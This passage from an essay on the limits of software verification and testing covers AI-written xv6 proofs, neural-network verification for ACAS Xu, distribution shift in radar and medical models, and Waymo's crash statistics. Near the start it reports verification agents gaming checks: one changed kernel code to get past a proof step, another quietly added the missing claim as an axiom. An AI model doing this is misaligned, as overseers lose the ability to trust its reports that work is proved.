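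The proof had to cover several processor cores sharing memory and a power failure at any moment, both of which were beyond the usual methods of 1985. Parnas also worried about unknown kinds of hardware failure, and a proof can cover only the kinds that someone has modeled. While working on the proof, the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, some of which could crash the kernel.

xv6 is no longer than seL4, and 10 million lines of SDI software would be about 1,500 times as long. So the main change since 2009 is in the effort. The premise about size is weaker than it was for conventional code, but nobody has shown that proof works at the scale of SDI.

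People still had to check that the theorem was the right one. At one stage the crash-safety theorem was worthless because it assumed that every restart returned the disk to its original contents. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that Kaashoek and Zeldovich had not read in full. Another time, agents could not prove a step because the kernel had a bug. One agent changed the kernel's code to get past it. Another added the missing claim as an axiom, which was discovered through an automatic report of all the axioms. The most general theorem about xv6 depends on 6,660 lines of the project's own definitions, about as many lines as the kernel has.

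The researchers also had to check that the official model of the processor matched the machine. They found an error in the model, and ran short test programs on an emulator and two other implementations to check that the model allowed the same results. This is the kind of outside evidence Barwise had in mind.

Other projects report similar savings and similar problems. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote and verified security software, and the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. One remaining defect, a transposed step in deriving encryption keys, passed every proof the tool required. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs for checking the answers of other software. Independent reviews and tests found several serious errors in work that had passed the agent's own checks. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents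 build whole collections of verified code, 82 of 344 runs succeeded completely.

### Automatic programming

Parnas had also dismissed automatic programming, the idea that people would write a specification and a computer would find the program. He wrote that the phrase had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people had at the time. He argued that writing a specification that described a method was already programming, and that a program generated from a description of only the desired result would usually be "woefully inefficient".

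Parnas was wrong about efficiency. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. Claude Code wrote one of the 13 programs over two months for a team at Stony Brook University. It came second, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and gave no incorrect answers. But Parnas also warned that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in algorithms, and the worthless crash theorem is a good example.

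A network that gives steering advice to an aircraft has to be right immediately, so the proof has to be about the network itself. Nobody has proved anything about the language model behind Claude Code, but with xv6 that does not matter much, because the proof assistant checks what the model writes.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The original version of ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table. For each combination of positions and speeds, the table has a score for each of five options: clear of conflict (no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 networks to imitate it, which together take up about three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the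 two aircraft reach the same altitude.

A network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its direction and heading, and the two speeds. It has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. A held-out test can show how closely the networks match the table on average, but a collision might depend on one rare combination of inputs. Since the inputs are physical quantities, people can write requirements for whole ranges of them. One requirement concerns a distant and much slower aircraft:

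$$\rho \ge 55{,}948,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 1{,}145,\quad v_{\text{other}} \le 60 \;\Longrightarrow\; s_{\text{clear}} \le 1{,}500.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance in feet (the threshold is about 17 km), the speeds are in feet per second, and $s_{\text{clear}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict". In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties and introduced a method, Reluplex, to check them.

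### Reluplex on two neurons

The name combines the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, with ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with two neurons is enough to show how it works:

$$y = \max(0,\,x) + \max(0,\,1-x), \qquad -2 \le x \le 2.$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is always above 0.5. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an $x$ in the range for which $y$ is 0.5 or less. It gives each neuron two variables, $b$ for the value before the ReLU and $f$ for the value after it. Here, $b_1 = x$, $b_2 = 1-x$ and $y = f_1 + f_2$, with $f_1$ and $f_2$ at least zero. Reluplex first ignores the rule that $f = \max(0, b)$, which leaves only linear equations and inequalities for the simplex method to solve. It then fixes violations of that rule one at a time.

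| Step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $f_2$ should be 1 |
| Raise $f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $y$ is above 0.5 |
| Lower $f_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $f_2$ should be 1 |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $f_1$ should be 0.5 |
| Raise $f_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $y$ is above 0.5 |

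A repair can cause a new problem, so after several repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the search into two cases, one where the neuron outputs zero and one where it passes its input through unchanged.

- If $x \le 0$, the first neuron outputs 0. Then $1-x$ is at least 1, so the second neuron must pass it through, and $y$ is at least 1.
- If $x \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs $x$, and the second needs a split of its own. For $x$ up to 1, $y = x + (1-x) = 1$. For $x$ above 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and $y = x$, which is more than 1.

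No case allows $y$ to be 0.5 or less, so the property holds for every $x$ in the range, including those that nobody would have tested. If the claim had been that $y$ always stays below 1.5, the search would have stopped at a counterexample such as $x = 1.5$. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it.

With 300 neurons there could be $2^{300}$ cases, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them because the limits on the inputs often determine what a neuron does, as $x \le 0$ did for the second neuron above. Even so, checking one property of one ACAS Xu network could take days, and some of the original runs did not finish.

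### What the verifiers found

The 2026 competition tested four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 cases. Ladner and colleagues report proofs for 139 of them and counterexamples for the other 47. Three programs settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per case.

All 45 networks have the property in the formula above. Most of the counterexamples violate another property, which requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst of the five options in the same situation. A network that breaks this rule advises an aircraft to turn because of something slow and far away, which is probably more of a nuisance than a danger. Katz and colleagues also applied some of the properties to fewer networks than the competition does, so 47 may overstate the number of real faults. Even proving all ten properties for a network would not prove that its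 advice prevents collisions, which also depends on how the aircraft respond.

Parnas's argument is weaker for systems like ACAS Xu, because the networks are small enough for existing verification methods and people can write at least part of the specification.

### Larger networks

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, first calculates limits on each neuron's output from the limits on the inputs. In the two-neuron network with $x$ between 0 and 1, each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding these limits shows only that $y$ is between 0 and 2. The program gets tighter limits by tracking linear formulas, which here are $x$ and $1-x$ and add up to exactly 1. If the limits are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, much as Reluplex does, and works on many of them at once on a graphics chip.

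These are its results on some of the competition's benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Cases | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers for chatbot safety | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
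| VGG16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which makes them much easier to prove. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the vision transformer cases unsettled, even though those networks have only two or three layers. Language models are closer in design to the vision transformers than to VGG16, and one of them, GPT-3, has more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG16.

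The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, although a faulty output file could be enough to count. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so the test could hardly expose a program that wrongly reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do for ordinary software. A small gap of the kind Fetzer described also remains, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. A counterexample very close to the limit may therefore work on one machine and not on another.

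### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

For image classifiers, nearly all of these properties concern small changes to one photograph. If $x$ is a photograph that a person has labelled, the verifier tries to prove that

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the network gives } x' \text{ the same label as } x.$$

The left-hand side means that no colour value differs by more than $\varepsilon$, which is 1/255 for the vision transformers. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look practically the same to a person.

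To prove that a network recognises pedestrians in general, engineers would need a formula that is true of the pixel values when the image shows a pedestrian and false otherwise. "Far away" is easy to express for ACAS Xu because distance is an input, but no pixel has a similar meaning. A pedestrian can be anywhere in the picture, at any size, partly hidden or pushing a bicycle, and the colour values are different each time. If someone found such a formula, a program could use it to detect pedestrians without the network. Proofs about labelled photographs would have covered the woman in Tempe only if one of those photographs had almost the same pixel values as the image the car's camera recorded.

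Parnas's argument about specifications is stronger for image classifiers than it was for SDI. The SDI engineers lacked facts about the enemy, whereas people know what a pedestrian looks like but can't write it down in a form that a verifier can use.

Even the limited property is hard to prove. A network from the competition, trained to be easy to verify, classified 57.2 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was both correct and stable under changes of up to 8/255 for 35.5 per cent of the test images. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard withstands the known attacks of that size on 73.7 per cent of test images. It may be that robust, but resisting known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof.

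One way around the missing formula is to generate the images with another network. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network produces the image a camera would record with a vehicle at a given distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one network. Its inputs are the distance and four numbers that vary the scene, so the requirement that the estimate be close to the true distance is again an inequality. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that those include everything a real camera might record.

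## A wrong picture of the world: the Thule moonrise, and distribution shift

Smith thought every proof about a computer system that acts in the world has a gap like the one between generated images and real camera images. He opened *The Limits of Correctness* with a false alarm that he believed no such proof would have prevented.

### The moon over Greenland

In 1960 the US Air Force finished the first station of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) at Thule, in north-western Greenland. The station's four search radars each sent two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, over the northern approaches from the Soviet Union. A computer could estimate a missile's path from the echoes and predict roughly where it would land. The results went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado.

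On 5 October, only a few days after the station began running, the moon rose through the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official US Air Defense Command history, this set off NORAD's highest alarm level, level five.

The radars were meant to detect objects up to about 4,600 km away, and the moon is more than 80 times as far. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the moon's echo took 2.6 seconds and looked just like an echo from a much nearer missile. This was probably because a radar sends out a stream of pulses and matches each echo with the latest pulse. If the radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds, for example, this method works for anything within 4,600 km, whose echo returns within 0.031 seconds. But if an echo from the moon takes 2.61 seconds,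 another 65 pulses have gone out by then, the last of them only 0.01 seconds earlier, so the radar places the moon 1,500 km away.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Smith relied on press reports, and wrote that an informal conference decided against a counter-attack because the system was new, international tension was low and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. Borning adds that the system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9 per cent. Time describes bombers waiting on runways and "a frantic flap" across the continent. In Ray's much calmer history, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had predicted no impact points. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret study for the Defense Department, agree, and add that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers,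 also treated it as false. Neither official account mentions 99.9 per cent. The military had some reason to present itself as calm, but it wrote these accounts for its own use, so the danger was probably smaller than the popular versions suggest.

Smith's argument depends on the radar having worked properly, which nobody disputes, and not on how close the alarm came to causing a war. According to Ray's summary, the 1957 requirement called for the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena but did not mention the moon.

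Engineers soon found a way to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. Electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas then caused more false alarms, and after that satellites and their fragments did, until another modification in July 1961. The moon had always been there, but the first satellite had reached orbit only a month before the Air Force wrote its requirement. So a system's picture of the world can be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong as the world changes. As late as October 1979, a radar falsely reported a missile launch after detecting a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

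### The training tape

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, but he was not aboard. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from calling President Carter when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

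Smith wrote that an operator had mounted a training tape on a spare computer, which happened to take over when the main one had a problem. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Nobody could reproduce the exact failure, and NORAD's commander did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one. After the incident it got a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

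In either version, the display software may have handled its input perfectly. It was built to assume that the input described the real sky, which was false for a few minutes. In 2026 some language models made the opposite mistake and took real computer systems for a simulation.

### Program, model and world

Smith begins by arguing that people can't describe the whole world to a computer, so they design a program around a model, a simplified picture of the features that matter for the task. A program that controls a patient's drugs may need the patient's weight but not their taste in music. Some traffic lights detect cars by their metal, so they often miss bicycles. Smith once saw a light turn green for the cross traffic when a tractor was only halfway across the junction, because the system's model of traffic didn't allow for anything so slow.

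A model is usable because it leaves things out, but the program's actions affect the real world, including what the model omits. The drug acts on the whole patient, and the tractor is in the middle of the junction even if the model doesn't include it.

Engineers who want to prove a program correct write a specification in terms of the same model. The proof then shows that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness". His example is a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. A program that answers 1 and 14 when given 14 meets this specification. If the specification also rules out 1, the program can still meet it by answering −1 and −14.

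Anyone who runs that program will notice the problem, but a mistake in the model may stay hidden until a case arises that the model omits. If the designers of BMEWS had proved their software correct, the proof would have used their own list of things that return echoes, which did not include the moon. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith said that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

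He thought simulation had the same limit. People build a simulation from their model of the world, so it can expose a program's bad behavior within that model but not errors in the model itself. For example, a simulated attack on North America would have included a moonrise only if someone had already thought of the moon.

### Ladkin's reply

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin thought Smith had claimed too much. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, distinguishes two things that people call models. One is a facsimile, such as the small aircraft that engineers put in a wind tunnel, which differs from the real one in size and material. The other is an abstraction, which describes some features of a thing and omits the rest. The omissions don't make the description false. "There are five oranges in the bowl" is exactly true, though it leaves out nearly everything about the oranges.

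Ladkin also borrowed an argument that the philosopher George Berkeley had used against John Locke. If people had access only to their models, they could not tell whether a model resembled the world. They evidently can tell, at least sometimes, so they must have some access to the world. They can therefore sometimes put facts about the world directly into a specification, without going through a model.

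Ladkin concluded that some systems can be proved to meet their real requirements. For example, mathematics defines exactly what it means to find the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. Hardware can still break, so engineers can prove the weaker statement that either the answer is right or the hardware has failed. He conceded that there may be no exact way to check whether a drug dispenser or a missile warning system behaves as intended.

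This seems right as a correction to Smith's general claim, but it hardly affects the case Smith cared about. The trouble at Thule was that the system relied on a false generalisation about what returns echoes, not that its designers left out irrelevant details. Ladkin is also right that people can compare a model with the world, but for an early-warning system they have to do this by observation, and observations cover only what has happened so far. Most learned systems are in the same position, because developers rarely need to train a network for a task as exactly defined as finding common divisors.

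### Training on P, using on Q

Smith assumed that programmers write their model of the world into the program explicitly. Nobody does this for a learned system, whose picture of the world comes from its examples. Statisticians describe the problem with two probability distributions. Let $P(x, y)$ be the training distribution, the probability that a training example has input $x$ and correct label $y$, and let $Q(x, y)$ be the same for the cases the system meets in use. There is a distribution shift whenever $P \neq Q$. A joint distribution can be split in two ways,

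$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

and this gives three basic kinds of shift.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example for a spam filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the mix of inputs | $P(y \mid x)$ | A user falls ill and gets far more mail from hospitals |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, how common each label is | $P(x \mid y)$ | The share of spam rises, but spam looks the same as before |
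| Concept shift | $P(y \mid x)$, the right label for an input | Often $P(x)$ | Users start to treat newsletters they once wanted as junk |

Real shifts usually combine these, and an enemy can also cause one on purpose.

A covariate shift can greatly reduce a model's accuracy without any change in the model. Suppose developers test a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, 500 of which show streets at night. It gets 98 per cent of the daytime images right but only 38 per cent of the night ones. It therefore makes 190 mistakes by day and 310 by night, or 500 in all, and the developers report an accuracy of 95 per cent. If a share $q$ of the images in use show streets at night, the accuracy is $0.98 - 0.60q$.

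| Share of night images | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 80% | 50% |

A delivery company that works mostly after dark would find the detector nearly useless. The developers could have predicted this if they had reported the two accuracies separately, but they could not have predicted a similar failure on a group they had never thought to record, or on one missing from their images.

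A label shift can ruin a system without changing its accuracy. A filter might catch 95 per cent of spam and wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine mail. If half of all messages are spam, 95 per cent of the messages it flags are spam. If only 1 per cent are, that figure falls to 16 per cent, although the filter still classifies 95 per cent of all messages correctly. Missile warning is an extreme case. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences in 18 months at which officers assessed detections of possible threats to North America, and none of the detections was an attack.

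### New test sets for ImageNet

Even careful researchers can cause a distribution shift by accident. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to make a new ImageNet test set as similar as possible to the old one. They wanted to know whether a decade of competition on the same test images had produced models that did well only on those images.

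The researchers collected photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources, and asked paid online workers to pick out those that belonged to a given category, with instructions like those for the original data set. They mixed in images from the old test set to compare how often workers picked old and new ones. They then chose ten new images for each of the 1,000 categories, matching how often workers had picked the old ones.

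Every model did worse on the new images. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1 to 63.3 per cent, and that of the best model tested fell from 82.9 to 72.2. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test came with slightly more than one extra point on the new one. The drop therefore more likely came from a difference between the images than from researchers tuning their models to the old ones, because such tuning should have reduced the lead of the later, higher-scoring models.

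Two further test sets, made from images that the workers picked more often, showed how sensitive the scores were to this choice.

| Test set | How often workers picked its images | Average change in accuracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 71% | |
| New, matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 |
| New, easier images | 85% | −3.2 |
| New, easiest images | 93% | +2.1 |

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a subtle fault in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the rates were noisy. The new candidate images were on average less clear than the old ones, so a high rate among them was more often due to luck. The matched images were therefore harder than they seemed. After the researchers corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained, which makes the result less alarming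 for the models. The finding also illustrates Smith's point, since experts trying to copy a distribution with the original instructions still got a different one.

Broader training data helps. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP and a standard network trained on ImageNet both scored 76.2 per cent on the original test, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60 per cent and the standard network 25. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reported about 88 per cent on the original test and 81 per cent on the new one for a model that Meta trained on 1.7 billion images. The remaining gap of about seven points is smaller than ResNet-50's.

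### The Epic sepsis model

Distribution shift in a hospital's model can affect patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient records from three health systems.

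In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

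At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were as follows.

| | Alert | No alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient developed sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. Doctors had already started treating many of the patients it found. It identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

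Distribution shift may not be the whole explanation. The researchers counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis. When they included the first three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figure. By then doctors have often ordered tests and drugs, and those orders appear in the patient's record, so the model may partly have been detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. If so, it was detecting something other than what the hospital cared about, and some of the failure would have happened even without a shift.

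The pandemic then caused a shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent in the first weeks while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

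### Language models and their users

Current language models have trained on so much text that few subjects are entirely new to them, but the world still changes after their training data end. "Who is the prime minister?" is an example of concept shift, because the question stays the same while the right answer changes. Letting the model search the web largely solves this problem.

Differences between test questions and real users are harder to deal with. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

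When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was no better than the group that did not use the models. Users often left out important details and sometimes did not follow good suggestions. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people would have trouble. This is the limit Smith described, since the simulation contained its makers' idea of a patient.

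The three models date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. But lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem even then, so only another trial with real users, not better exam scores alone, could show that the gap has closed.

### Measuring a shift

Smith's argument applies unchanged to learned systems. A proof about a network still does not show whether its training examples represent the world, and a simulator still contains only what its makers put in. A network also lacks a list like the one in the BMEWS requirement, whose readers could at least have asked what else in the sky returns an echo.

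Developers of a learned system can test it on held-out examples, which are usually records of real events. Unlike a proof or a simulation, this test compares the system's answers with the world, or at least with the part of it the developers sampled. They can also look for signs that the world no longer matches that sample. One simple method is to train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. If it succeeds much more often than chance, the inputs have changed.

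For a label shift, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to estimate the new label frequencies without any new labels. Take the filter that flags 95 per cent of spam and 5 per cent of genuine mail. If a share $q$ of the messages is now spam, the share it flags is

$$r = 0.95q + 0.05(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.90q.$$

If the spam filter flags 32 per cent of this month's mail, then $q$, the share that is actually spam, is about 30 per cent, and the makers can adjust the filter accordingly. The estimate is reliable only if spam and genuine mail each look the same as before. When users change their minds about whether newsletters are spam, the mail itself may not change at all, and the makers will find out only by collecting new labels.

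Retraining also requires examples from the new distribution, so the system has to meet some of the new cases before anyone can fix it. Smith allowed that people and machines can learn from acting on a bad model if they have "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes and failures". The engineers at Thule had that luxury, and Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that they had a reliable fix within a few weeks. As Parnas had argued, SDI's engineers would not have had the same chance to recover.

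## Testing for rare failures: Waymo's driverless miles

The engineers at Thule found their system's mistakes by running it. Anyone who can do that can also count the failures and estimate how often more will occur. This gets difficult when failures are supposed to be very rare, because even a long run without any is weak evidence that they are that rare.

Software engineers knew this in the 1980s. In *Building Safe Software*, Leveson (1986) wrote that safety-critical systems often had requirements such as one failure in a thousand years. She wrote that engineers could not guarantee that software would meet these requirements, or even measure whether it did. Two 1993 papers worked out the statistics in detail.

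### Three divided by n

Suppose a program has the same small chance $\lambda$ of failing in every hour of use. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is

$$(1-\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\lambda n}.$$

If $\lambda$ were large, a clean run would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent, so they look for the value of $\lambda$ at which a clean run of $n$ hours would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

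$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \;\Longrightarrow\; \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the program fails no more than three times per thousand hours.

Aviation requires far more than that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the usual requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure. The requirement exempted software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable when engineers quantify every other risk. Showing by testing that software meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at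 once would reduce this to 34 years.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't help much. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would make the program reliable enough for an aircraft, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

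They also put the problem in another way. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 100,000. A tester could justify more confidence only with good reasons to trust the program before the test began, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that past projects or development methods usually provide such reasons.

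All of this assumes that the test inputs match the operational profile, the program stays the same throughout, and someone notices every failure. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is right can take much longer than producing it.

### Thirty missile attacks

Parnas wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Even minor changes to military aircraft software went through ground tests and then flight tests in near-battle conditions, and bugs still appeared in battle. The SDI software would have had no such tests.

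SDI did not need to be nearly as reliable as an airliner. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it would fail in at most one battle in ten, its managers would have needed 29 full-scale trials without a failure, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. That is few by the standards of software testing, but a realistic trial would have required thousands of missiles, with the decoys and tactics the Soviet Union would really use. Engineers could have run any number of simulated attacks, but Smith's objection to simulation would have applied to all of them. SDI's managers therefore lacked even one realistic trial, which is a different problem from the length of the test an airliner needs.

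### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are much easier to test than SDI, because companies can run them on real roads, at first with a person ready to take over. The question is how far the cars have to drive in these tests.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how many miles driverless cars would need to cover to demonstrate their safety. Road accidents were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the formula above, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. This would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

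Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven nearly as far as the first of these estimates. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
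| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same places. They leave out freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever is at fault. It has to report even minor contact to the regulator, but people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

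Because serious crashes are so rare, luck might have more effect on their number. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. For a count of three, the standard method Waymo uses to calculate 95 per cent confidence intervals gives a range of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the top of the range is 85 per cent below the human rate.

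Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, because its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over that distance, so an average driver would have a 15 per cent chance of having none by luck.

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the cars might do less well against a sober and attentive driver. Waymo did not adjust the figures for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. It did the analysis itself, although it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the institute reports 81 per cent fewer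 injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own result.

Waymo does not report a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo was better. The argument from testing is still weaker for driverless cars than it was for SDI, because Waymo has enough evidence to show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, even if it can't yet say how often they kill people.

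### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

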